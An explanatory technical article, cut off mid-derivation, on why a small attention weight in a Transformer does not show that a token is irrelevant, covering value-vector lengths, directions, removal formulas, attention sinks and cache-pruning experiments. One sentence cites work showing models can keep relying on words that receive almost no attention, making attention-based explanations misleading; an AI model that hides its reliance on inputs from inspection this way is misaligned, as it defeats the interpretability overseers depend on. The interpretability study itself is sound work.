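# Why a low attention weight does not show that an input is irrelevant

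## What an attention weight is and what "irrelevant" would mean

A Transformer is a neural network that handles its input as a sequence of tokens, units such as word pieces or patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models still build on it. Attention is the part of the network that carries information from one token to another. At each position in the sequence, the model computes a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, for every token it can draw on, and mixes the tokens in those proportions. Anyone who runs an open model can save and plot these weights, and many people use the plots to judge which tokens mattered. Concluding that a token with a tiny weight was irrelevant is often a mistake, because the weight is only one factor in one term of a long calculation.

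### From tokens to weights

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original Transformer), and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two main sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, and the feed-forward sublayer that follows uses a small network to transform each position's vector separately.

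The attention sublayer consists of several heads, which run the same kind of computation in parallel with different matrices. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ when it enters the sublayer. One head makes three shorter vectors out of it, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_j = x_j W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K + b^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V + b^V$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ (some models leave the offsets out). To update position $i$, the head compares the query from $i$ with the key from each token $j$, and the comparison gives a score:

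$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Softmax makes every weight positive and each head's weights at a given position sum to 1. In a model that generates text, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0.

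Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now add a fourth token with a score of 4. The third token's weight drops from 0.09 to 0.015, though the token and its match with the query haven't changed. Each weight is a share of the total, so it can be small just because other tokens have high scores.

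### What the weights multiply

The head uses its weights to average the value vectors, and an output matrix $W^O$ then brings the result back to the full vector size:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and adding afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to rewrite the head's output as a sum over tokens:

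$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The vector $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s projected value. The token's contribution to the sum is this vector multiplied by its attention weight, so the weight alone does not determine the contribution.

The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector that was already at position $i$. With $h$ numbering the heads:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j)$$

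The path that carries $x_i$ past the heads is called the residual connection, and the feed-forward sublayer has one too. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The original Transformer normalised after each addition, while Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that normalise both before and after each sublayer. When normalisation comes before the sublayer, the $x_j$ inside $f$ is the normalised vector. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) writes the sum this way for current language models.

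In the textbook layer, $W^Q$ and $W^K$ set a token's weight, and $W^V$ and $W^O$ set its projected value. The two pairs of matrices share no entries, so a token can have a small weight and a large projected value, or the reverse. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes which tokens a head moves information from as separable from what information it moves.

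*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to answer "Yuki" after reading a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its projected value points in a direction unrelated to the answer, so it adds about 0 to the score of "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 on the same words and adds 1.3 to that score. The numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies in any Transformer.

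Some recent models do not fully separate keys from values. The larger Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in their global attention layers, which cover the whole context. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) gives the exact relation for the 31B model. The value is the normalised key projection, and the key is that same vector with each entry multiplied by a fixed number and a quarter of the entries rotated according to the token's position. In these layers, what a token supplies is therefore tied to how it matches a query. But the query still comes from its own matrix and from a different position, so the same value can get a weight of 0.9 at one position and 0.001 at the next.

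The DeepSeek-V4 models depart further from standard attention (DeepSeek, 2026). They use a single vector as both key and value. Outside a window of recent tokens, each vector represents a compressed block of tokens, so its weight applies to the whole block and doesn't show which token in the block mattered. DeepSeek also adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax. A head's weights can then sum to less than 1, even to nearly 0, so a token's weight can be small without any other token having a large one.

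### One weight among many

An attention weight belongs to one head, in one layer, at one query position, so a token has many weights rather than one. The encoder of the original Transformer had six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 separate weights from any one position to any other. Gemma 4 31B has 32 query heads in each of its ten global layers, which makes 320 weights for each pair of positions in those layers. Its other 50 layers cover only the last 1,024 tokens, so a token further back has no weight in them, regardless of its content.

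To get a single number, analysts often average over heads. That can hide a great deal, as an invented case with two heads and three tokens shows:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Token A has the lowest average weight. Yet head 1 gives A more weight than B and C together, and if the model uses head 1 to find the answer, A may be the token the output depends on. With more heads, a high weight in one head is even harder to see in the average. If one head out of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.60 and the other 31 give it 0.01 each, the average is below 0.03.

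*Full Attention Strikes Back (2026)* found that in two Qwen3 models, only a small subset of attention heads was good at retrieving material from far back in the text, and most heads scored low. Vaswani and colleagues had given dilution as a reason for using several heads, writing that averaging in a single head prevents the model from drawing on different kinds of information at different positions.

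A more basic objection to the average is that the layer never computes it. The layer sums $a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)$ over the heads, and each head has its own $f^h$. The mean weight could stand in for that sum only if every head projected the token to the same value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also note that softmax normalises the weights within each head separately, so a weight of 0.3 looks the same in a head with a weak output as in one with a strong output.

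### Contribution and influence

"Irrelevant" needs a definition before we can test for it, and two possible definitions are easy to confuse. The first uses a token's contribution to a head's output, which is its term in the sum, $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, with everything else held fixed. Elhage and colleagues make this idea exact with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have only attention sublayers and no normalisation, the final scores are then a linear function of the tokens, so one can divide the output exactly among them.

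Influence is a matter of intervention: how much does the output change when somebody changes or removes the token? The two can come apart even inside a single head. Setting the token's value vector to zero while keeping all weights (value zeroing) subtracts the contribution exactly, if the head has no offsets. Deleting the token from the head lets the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again (removal with renormalisation). In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, deleting the third token raises the other two weights from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27. A line of algebra gives the change in the head's output:

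$$\Delta y_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}}\,\big(y_i - f(x_j)\big)$$

If a token has a weight of 0.9 and its projected value equals the head's output, it contributes 90% of the sum, but deleting it changes nothing because the remaining tokens average out to the same vector. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a projected value of zero contributes nothing to the sum, but deleting it doubles the output because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

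Influence is the better notion of relevance, since someone who calls an input irrelevant usually means that the model would have answered the same without it. Measuring influence requires choosing what replaces the token and which output to compare, either the single most likely next token or the whole distribution over next tokens. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for reducing false statements in image descriptions, compares a vision-language model's next-token distributions with and without all the image tokens. The distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical, shrank sharply as the description grew longer, so the image influenced late words much less than early ones.

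### Direct and total effect

A head's output in one layer is also only an intermediate result. A token's direct effect is the change it makes to the output of one attention sublayer through that sublayer's own attention weights. Its total effect is the change it makes to the model's final output by all routes. The feed-forward sublayer and all later layers can amplify a small change in the attention sublayer's output or undo a large one. Elhage and colleagues show that, in models with two attention layers, one head's output can alter the values that a later head passes on, as well as the later queries and keys, and therefore the later attention weights.

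*VisiPruner (2025)*, a method for discarding image tokens to save computation, tests whether an image token matters by masking it and measuring how much the attention output at the last input position changes in angle and distance. This captures only the token's direct effect, though that is still more than the attention weight captures. Measuring the change in the final output would capture the total effect, but it would take more effort.

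The two effects can differ widely, as Gema and colleagues found in an experiment on heads instead of tokens. They scored each head by how much it adds directly to the score of the correct answer, not counting its effects through later parts of the model, and separated what came from the relevant passage from what came from the surrounding filler text. Then they disabled heads by replacing each one's query with an average query. In the language model Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads that drew most on the relevant passage cut the answer quality, measured by overlap with the reference answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling heads with equally large direct contributions that came mainly from the filler left the quality close to its original level.

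### The inference and its appeal

Concluding that a token was irrelevant to the output because it received a small attention weight takes four steps. The first goes from a small $a_{ij}$ to a small $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, the second from one head to the whole layer, the third from a contribution calculated with the weights held fixed to the effect of a real change, and the fourth from one layer to the final output. Each step needs its own assumption, and people who read attention plots seldom state any of them. Kobayashi and colleagues identified the first assumption, that a larger weight means a larger contribution, as the common premise of a line of studies of language models.

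The reading caught on because the weights are easy to obtain and look like percentages of responsibility. An ordinary run of the model produces them, although some fast implementations do not keep them, and they are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues encouraged the reading when they remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure. Engineering work also treats attention as a measure of importance. Anand and colleagues define a token's importance as its mean weight over the heads of one layer and call the least-attended tokens the least important, although the same paper measures the influence of the image by removing it. *ACPruner (2026)* decides which image tokens to keep partly by the attention they receive from a summary token in the vision encoder.

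The weights do carry some information. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by weights alone, without the projected values, disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B still lowered answer quality to 0.148. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads did more damage when they were ranked by weights alone (quality fell to 0.118) than when the ranking included the values (0.369).

The most direct support for treating low-attention inputs as irrelevant comes from masking. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow (2026)* ranked image tokens by the attention between them and the text, and found that masking the lowest-ranked tokens changed performance little, while masking the highest-ranked ones seriously damaged it. This is good evidence that the model could do without reading the lowest-ranked tokens directly, but weaker evidence that they were irrelevant,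 because the remaining image tokens could still draw on them and pass their content to the text. Within a single layer, *Focus Matters (2026)* found that the least-attended quarter of image tokens affected the attention output more than their small share of the weight would suggest.

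## How a long value vector makes up for a small weight

An attention weight scales a vector, and if the vector is long enough, the result is long even when the weight is small. This is the simplest route by which a low-weight token affects the output. Kobayashi and colleagues built a method on it, which they call norm-based analysis. The norm of a vector is its length in the ordinary geometric sense, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm-based analysis scores a token by the length of its weighted projected value:

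$$\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

An attention weight is never negative, so the length of a weighted projected value vector equals the weight times the length of the projected value vector. If all projected value vectors in a head had the same length, ranking tokens by this product would give the same order as ranking them by weight.

Take a head with three tokens and, to keep the arithmetic short, vectors with only two entries:

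| Token | Weight | Projected value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 12) | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 |

The head's output is the sum of the contributions, (0.6, 1.8). Token 3 has the lowest weight, yet its contribution is twice as long as either of the others. The contributions of tokens 1 and 2 are equally long, although token 1 has twice the weight.

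In general, a token with weight $p$ contributes more than a token with weight $q$ if its projected value is more than $q/p$ times as long. Token 3's projected value had to be more than 6 times as long as token 1's, and it is 12 times as long. For a token with a weight of 0.001 to match one with a weight of 0.5, its projected value must be 500 times as long. Weights can easily differ that much because softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 7 between two scores makes one weight about 1,100 times the other. The values are not exponentiated, so whether long values make up for small weights in a real model depends on how much the lengths vary within a head.

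To score a token for a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add its contributions from all the heads as vectors, then take the length of the sum. Adding the separate lengths would overstate the total wherever two heads push in opposite directions. Some other studies measure the value vector before the output matrix, which saves a multiplication but is less exact, since $W^O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses the projected length. It compares 67 models by multiplying each head's average attention to a position by the length of the vector the head writes from that position.

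### Zeroing a value and removing a token

Value zeroing is an intervention that subtracts a token's contribution from the attention output. The size of the resulting change equals the length of that contribution, which is what norm-based analysis measures. In the example, the changes are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2.

Removal with renormalisation gives different numbers. Write $p$ for the weight of the token to be removed, $v$ for its projected value and $a$ for the head's output. Let $r$ be the average of the remaining values, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The output is then a mixture of the token and everything else:

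$$a = p\,v + (1-p)\,r$$

Removing the token takes its exponential out of the softmax and leaves the other exponentials as they are. The other weights all grow by the same factor, $1/(1-p)$, and the new output is $r$. Solving the equation for $r$ and subtracting the old output gives the removal formula:

$$r - a = \frac{a - p\,v}{1-p} - a = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(a - v)$$

*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula and uses it to decide which tokens a language model can delete from its cache, the store of keys and values for earlier tokens. The formula also holds for a model like DeepSeek-V4, which has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, because that term acts like one more token whose value is zero.

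For token 1, the factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The difference between the output and the token's value is (−0.4, 1.8), with length 1.84, so the change is about 2.77. For token 3, the factor is only 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, but the difference is (0.6, −10.2), with length 10.22, so the change is about 1.14.

| Token | Weight | Change under value zeroing | Change under removal with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
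| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.14 |

Value zeroing ranks token 3 highest, but removal ranks token 1 highest. Removing token 1 raises token 3's weight from 0.1 to 0.25 and its contribution from 1.2 to 3, and the output moves from (0.6, 1.8) to (0, 4.5). Most of that movement comes from the increased weight on token 3's long value, and little comes from losing token 1's contribution. Tokens 1 and 2 tie under value zeroing, but their effects differ by a factor of ten under removal because token 2's value is already close to the average of the other two.

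Value zeroing measures what a token's content added to the sum, with the attention weights held fixed. Removal with renormalisation measures how the output depends on the token's presence, including the weight it kept away from other tokens. Value zeroing is the right test of whether a head used a word's content, but an engineer who plans to delete the word from the cache should use removal, because deletion will rescale the other weights.

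Rewriting the formula shows when the choice of test matters. Because $a - v$ equals $(1-p)(r - v)$, the change under removal is $p\,(r - v)$, while the change under value zeroing is $-p\,v$. The two differ by $p\,r$. This difference is small for a token with a low weight and a long value, such as token 3, which scores 1.20 on one test and 1.14 on the other, but it can be very large for a token with a high weight and a short value.

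*Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) proposes pruning the cache by multiplying each token's attention score by the length of its value vector (the sum of the absolute entries). Attention sinks, the tokens that receive much of the weight but carry little content, have very short value vectors, which makes this product so small that the method could delete them. Deleting them shifts the weights of all the other tokens and harms performance, so the method always keeps the first few tokens.

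### How much a small weight allows

The removal formula also limits what a low-weight token can do. Suppose that no projected value in the head is longer than $R$. The head's output is an average of these values with weights that sum to 1, so it cannot be longer than $R$ either. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, uses the same inequality to explain why attending to tokens with short values leaves a representation nearly unchanged. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are at most $2R$ apart, and so

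$$\|r - a\| \le \frac{2Rp}{1-p}$$

The other form of the formula gives a slightly tighter limit of $2Rp$, because $r$ is also an average of values no longer than $R$. At a weight of 0.01 the two limits are 0.0202$R$ and 0.02$R$, so the choice makes almost no difference for small weights. Under value zeroing the limit is $Rp$. In the example $R$ is 12, and removing token 3 could have changed the output by at most 2.4 but actually changed it by 1.14.

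A low weight is a fair guide to a small direct effect when no value vector in the head is much longer than the head's output. For example, if the longest value vector is three times as long as the output, removing a token with a weight of 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.6% of its length. A program can check this by computing the lengths of the value vectors and the output in the same run that produces the weights.

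The comparison with the head's output matters because the output can be much shorter than the values that went into it. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero, and all the other values have a length of 1, the output has a length of at most about 0.1. A token with a weight of just 0.02 then contributes a vector at least about a fifth as long as the whole output. The small weight is misleading here even though no value is unusually long, because the token with the large weight contributes almost nothing.

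The limit also applies only to one head at one position, and a layer adds up its heads. If a token has a weight of 0.01 in each of 32 heads, and each head has the same $R$, removing the token from all of them could change the layer's attention output by up to 0.64$R$. The limit allows a change this large, but only if the token's value vectors in all 32 heads are nearly maximal in length, oppose the other tokens' values, and contribute in the same direction. The limit also doesn't cover removing several low-weight tokens at once, or the change's effect on later layers.

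### What the lengths look like in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their method on the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. This version has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through it, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and up to 128 tokens long, including a marker at the beginning and a separator after each paragraph. For every head, they recorded the weights and the lengths of the projected values.

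They first checked whether the lengths vary enough to matter, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It averaged 0.22 over all heads, so a typical projected value was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean length for its head. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a thirteenfold difference, and even in the least variable head they ranged from 1.35 to 6.15.

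With a coefficient of variation of 0.22, very long values are rare. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 4.6% of the values in such a head can be longer than twice the mean, and at most 0.3% can be longer than five times the mean. In an average BERT head, length can therefore change which of two tokens with similar weights contributes more, but it can only rarely make a token contribute more than another that has five times the weight and a value of ordinary length. Very long values can be more common in heads whose value lengths vary more, such as the most variable one.

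The variation in length comes mostly from the projection matrices. The vectors that enter a layer have similar lengths, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute largely to layer normalisation. The matrices then stretch some directions more than others. In every head they sampled, the strongest stretch was at least 1.8 times the weakest. A token gets a long projected value mainly because its vector points in a direction that the head amplifies, so the same token can have a long value in one head and a short one in another.

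They then compared weights with lengths, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones:

| Kind of token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separators | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Separators drew large weights but had short projected value vectors, so in most heads they added very little to the sum. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts a great deal of attention on separators, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The short vectors explained this and fit the researchers' guess that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

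For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and value vector length was close to zero over some 1.9 billion pairs. BERT therefore does not systematically give longer value vectors to the words it attends to least. But a low weight is also no sign of a short vector, so the weights alone do not show how long the vectors are.

Word frequency predicts the length of a token's value vector much better than it predicts the token's attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common in BERT's training text and averaged each token's weight and length over all 144 heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length but only 0.06 with weight. Without special markers and punctuation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. Rarer words thus tend to have longer vectors, so if a rare noun and "the" receive the same weight, the noun will usually contribute more.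 Of the BERT results, this one comes closest to showing that attention plots understate the contribution of particular words.

In the second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer five times from different random starts and tried to identify which German word corresponds to each English word. They chose the German word with either the highest weight or the longest contribution, and compared the results with alignments made by people. In their better setting, which matches German words to the English word the model has just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for lengths. An established alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

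These gains are clear, but they again came mainly from correcting for a token with too much weight. The model often attended heavily to the marker at the end of the German sentence, but the marker's vectors were short. When the calculation included vector length, the marker no longer outranked the correct word.

### How often low-weight tokens have long values

Most of this evidence is about large weights on tokens with small value vectors, so it shows that a high weight can overstate a contribution. The same algebra implies that a low weight can hide a large contribution when the value vector is long, but this case needs its own evidence. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) provide some in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They found that models can keep relying on words that receive almost no attention, and that in one simple model those words' vectors had grown longer.

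Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) made the strongest claim about ordinary models. They concluded that tokens with very little attention can dominate the sum when their value vectors are long, and that it is misleading to read the weights without correcting for length. Their paper, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, mainly compares attention to a 1988 theory of memory, but an appendix examines value vectors in GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019. They ran eight texts through a small and a large version of GPT-2 and plotted attention weight against the weighted length of the value vector for 500,000 randomly chosen tokens from each version. Many tokens with very little attention had long vectors.

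The plots do not fully support that conclusion, because they pool all heads and layers. A token with a weight of 0.01 and a value vector of length 20 may come from a head in which every value vector is about that long, and its share of that head's total is then what its weight suggests. Showing that low-weight tokens dominate would require comparing them with the other tokens in the same head at the same position. Bricken and Pehlevan also trained a GPT-2 model whose value vectors all had the same length, and its performance during training was virtually identical to that of a normal one. This kind of model evidently does not need differences in length, although a model that has them may still use them.

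More recent measurements come from decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right and include most chatbot models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five of them from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Apart from the first token's, the value vectors within a head were similar enough in length that the paper's theory treats them as equal. The first token's value vector was typically only 0.05 to 0.30 times the usual length. *KVCompose* (2025), which presents a method for compressing the cache, reports lengths that vary by a factor of up to about 100. The two findings are compatible because this range depends on the most extreme lengths, and the short value vectors of first tokens may account for part of it.

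Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared attention weights with value lengths across all heads and layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using 32 sequences of 128 tokens. They measured the length of each projected value relative to the layer's output and found a correlation of −0.287 between the logarithms of weight and length. The first token has a very high weight and a very short value, which is enough to pull the correlation down, so the result may not mean that low-weight tokens generally have long values. They also found that lengths vary most among tokens with weights below 0.2, but far more tokens have low weights than high ones, and a larger group will usually show a wider range.

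In their other results, the first token received 0.708 of the attention weight on average, but only 0.159 once they multiplied the weights by the lengths. The other tokens' share of the total therefore rose from 29% to about 84%. So a typical low-weight token matters nearly three times as much as its weight suggests, because the first token's value vector is short, not because its own is long.

Among the remaining tokens, length changed the overall spread of attention very little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how widely a head spreads its attention using entropy, which went from 2.61 to 2.58 when they took length into account. Both figures correspond to an even spread over 13 or 14 tokens. However, entropy doesn't change when two tokens trade places. A regression partly addresses this by predicting each token's contribution along the direction of the layer's output, which depends on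 direction as well as length. Without the first token, weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these contributions, and weights multiplied by lengths explained 58%. With the first token included, the figures were 5.5% and 49%. Length is therefore decisive for the first token and makes a moderate difference for the others.

None of these studies counts how often a token with one of the smallest weights in a head makes one of the largest contributions. Mudarisov and colleagues come close by identifying, for every position, the token with the greatest product of weight and value vector length. In about 70% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, this token was most often neither the first token nor the current one. In 60% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, it was most often the first token, despite that token's short value vector. But they do not compare these tokens with the ones that had the highest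 weight, so it is unclear how many of them an attention plot would have missed.

Deletion experiments give indirect evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of the lowest-scoring tokens to zero in four models, sparing the attention sinks, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors identified dispensable tokens better than the weights alone. In *KVCompose*, the same correction modestly helped some Qwen models but clearly hurt Llama-3.1 8B. A possible explanation is that deleting a token from the cache, unlike zeroing its value, rescales the other weights. Multiplying weight by length does not account for this rescaling.

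The score that Zhang and colleagues use avoids this problem, because it starts from the removal formula. For each token they square the change that its removal would cause in a head's output, add up the squares over the last eight queries, and delete the tokens with the lowest totals. They compared this with SnapKV, which ranks tokens by attention weights over a similar window, on a test of long-text abilities with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Each method could keep 5% of the cache:

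| Model | Full cache | Ranked by weight (SnapKV) | Ranked by removal effect (DropKV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Ranking by weight lost between 5 and 11 points, compared with about 3 for ranking by removal effect. Nearly all of the difference came from two of the eleven tasks, which require finding a hidden item in a long text. On one of them, Qwen scored 16.4 with ranking by weight and 81.6 with ranking by removal effect. On the other nine tasks, the two methods scored within 3 points of each other in every model. Ranking by weight therefore kept what the model needed on most of these tasks, but discarded something essential on a few.

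It is harder to tell how much of that failure is due to long values. Squaring the changes favours a token that matters a great deal to a single query, whereas adding up plain weights does not. The removal effect also depends on the distance between a token's value and the head's output, so a value of ordinary length that points in an unusual direction also scores high. Taking values into account did not always help, either. CriticalKV, a method that minimises an upper limit on the change in the output, scored 78.7, 77.4 and 78.1 on the three models, slightly below SnapKV on Llama and slightly above it on the other two.

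## How contributions reinforce or cancel, and why some tokens absorb most of the weight

An attention head adds vectors, so the directions of the contributions matter as well as their lengths. Two contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. When the contributions of tokens with large weights cancel each other, a token with a small weight can supply much of the head's output.

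In the following invented case, all three projected values have length 4, so the correction for length changes nothing:

| Token | Weight | Projected value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | 0.45 | (−4, 0) | (−1.8, 0) |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.2) |

The output is (0.2, 0.2). Tokens A and B together have 95% of the weight, but their contributions partly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.2. Token C, with 5% of the weight, adds a vector of the same length.

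### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone account for direction by measuring how far each contribution reaches along the head's output $y_i$. They call the result a contribution weight:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} f(x_j)\cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\;\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|y_i\|}\;\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the projected value and the output. Its cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The contribution weight is therefore the attention weight times the relative length of the value times its alignment with the output. Since the contributions add up to $y_i$, the contribution weights sum to 1:

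$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)\big)\cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} = \frac{y_i\cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} = 1$$

Unlike attention weights, contribution weights can be negative or larger than 1. In the example they are 5 for A, −4.5 for B and 0.5 for C. In the previous section's example, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the contribution weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reverse order. Tokens 1 and 2 made contributions of equal length, but token 2's contribution weight is three times as large because its contribution points almost the same way as the output.

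The formula also works for a whole layer, with the summed output of all heads in place of $y_i$. The contribution weights then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so a head with a weak output gets a small share of the total.

A token with a contribution weight of 0 can still affect the output. Suppose one token contributes (1, 1) and another contributes (0, −1). The output is (1, 0), and the second token's contribution weight is 0 because its contribution is at right angles to the output. Without that token, the output would be (1, 1), which is 41% longer and points 45 degrees away. Value zeroing would detect this change, and the change could affect later layers.

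### How much direction matters in Llama

The regression on Llama-3.1-8B that showed a moderate effect of length also tested direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone sampled 5 million contributions from 32 educational web texts and measured how much of the variance in the contribution weights each combination of factors explained:

| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token only | Without the first token |
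|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and direction | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and direction | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, adding direction to the attention weight explains far more of the variation in contributions than adding length does. On a set of school mathematics problems, weight and direction together explained 86.3% of the variance when the first token was excluded. Accounting for direction also concentrates the contributions in fewer tokens, from the equivalent of 13 or 14 equally weighted tokens to about 10.

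A contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors, so the regressions in the table show which factors vary most, not whether contribution weights predict what the model does. The figure of 0.449 means that attention weights do carry a good deal of information about ordinary tokens. They mostly leave out the sign and size of the cosine, which averaged only 0.012 across the model. Values that reinforce the layer's output and values that oppose it are therefore almost in balance, and an attention weight can't distinguish them.

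### What happens when tokens are removed

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also covered direction in their value-zeroing tests, which had favoured correcting for length. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B to compare four scores: the attention weight, the weight times the value's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. For each head, they averaged each token's score over all later positions. They then zeroed the values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens in every layer and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

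Removing the tokens that a good score ranks highest should raise perplexity sharply, while removing those it ranks lowest should barely change it. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights performed best on both tests in all four models and at every removal rate, and attention weights alone performed worst. Accounting for direction brought the largest single improvement. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its normal accuracy on multiple-choice and reading questions at higher removal rates when the experimenters used contribution weights to choose which tokens to discard. The advantage was less consistent when they ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer, and results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

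These tests provide limited evidence about attention weights because value zeroing subtracts exactly the vector that a contribution weight measures, which favours scores based on values. Removing a token and renormalising the remaining weights could produce a different ranking of the scores.

The main tests also protected attention sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone lifted that protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, because the sinks were among the first tokens removed. Performance declined more smoothly when tokens were removed by contribution weight, which ranks sinks much lower. But Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scoring methods gave some of them low scores. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens damaged this model early because it depended on those sinks, even though they contributed little to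 the sum.

### Why attention sinks form

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head cannot give every token zero weight, even at a position where none is useful to it. It can still produce an output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is very short. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured this concentration in a language model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

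Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that such a token must have a short value. Suppose that the sink has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value in the head is longer than $R$. The other tokens can add at most $\varepsilon R$, so the sink's contribution can't be longer than $\delta + \varepsilon R$. Dividing by the sink's weight gives a limit on the length of its value $v_s$:

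$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon R}{1-\varepsilon}$$

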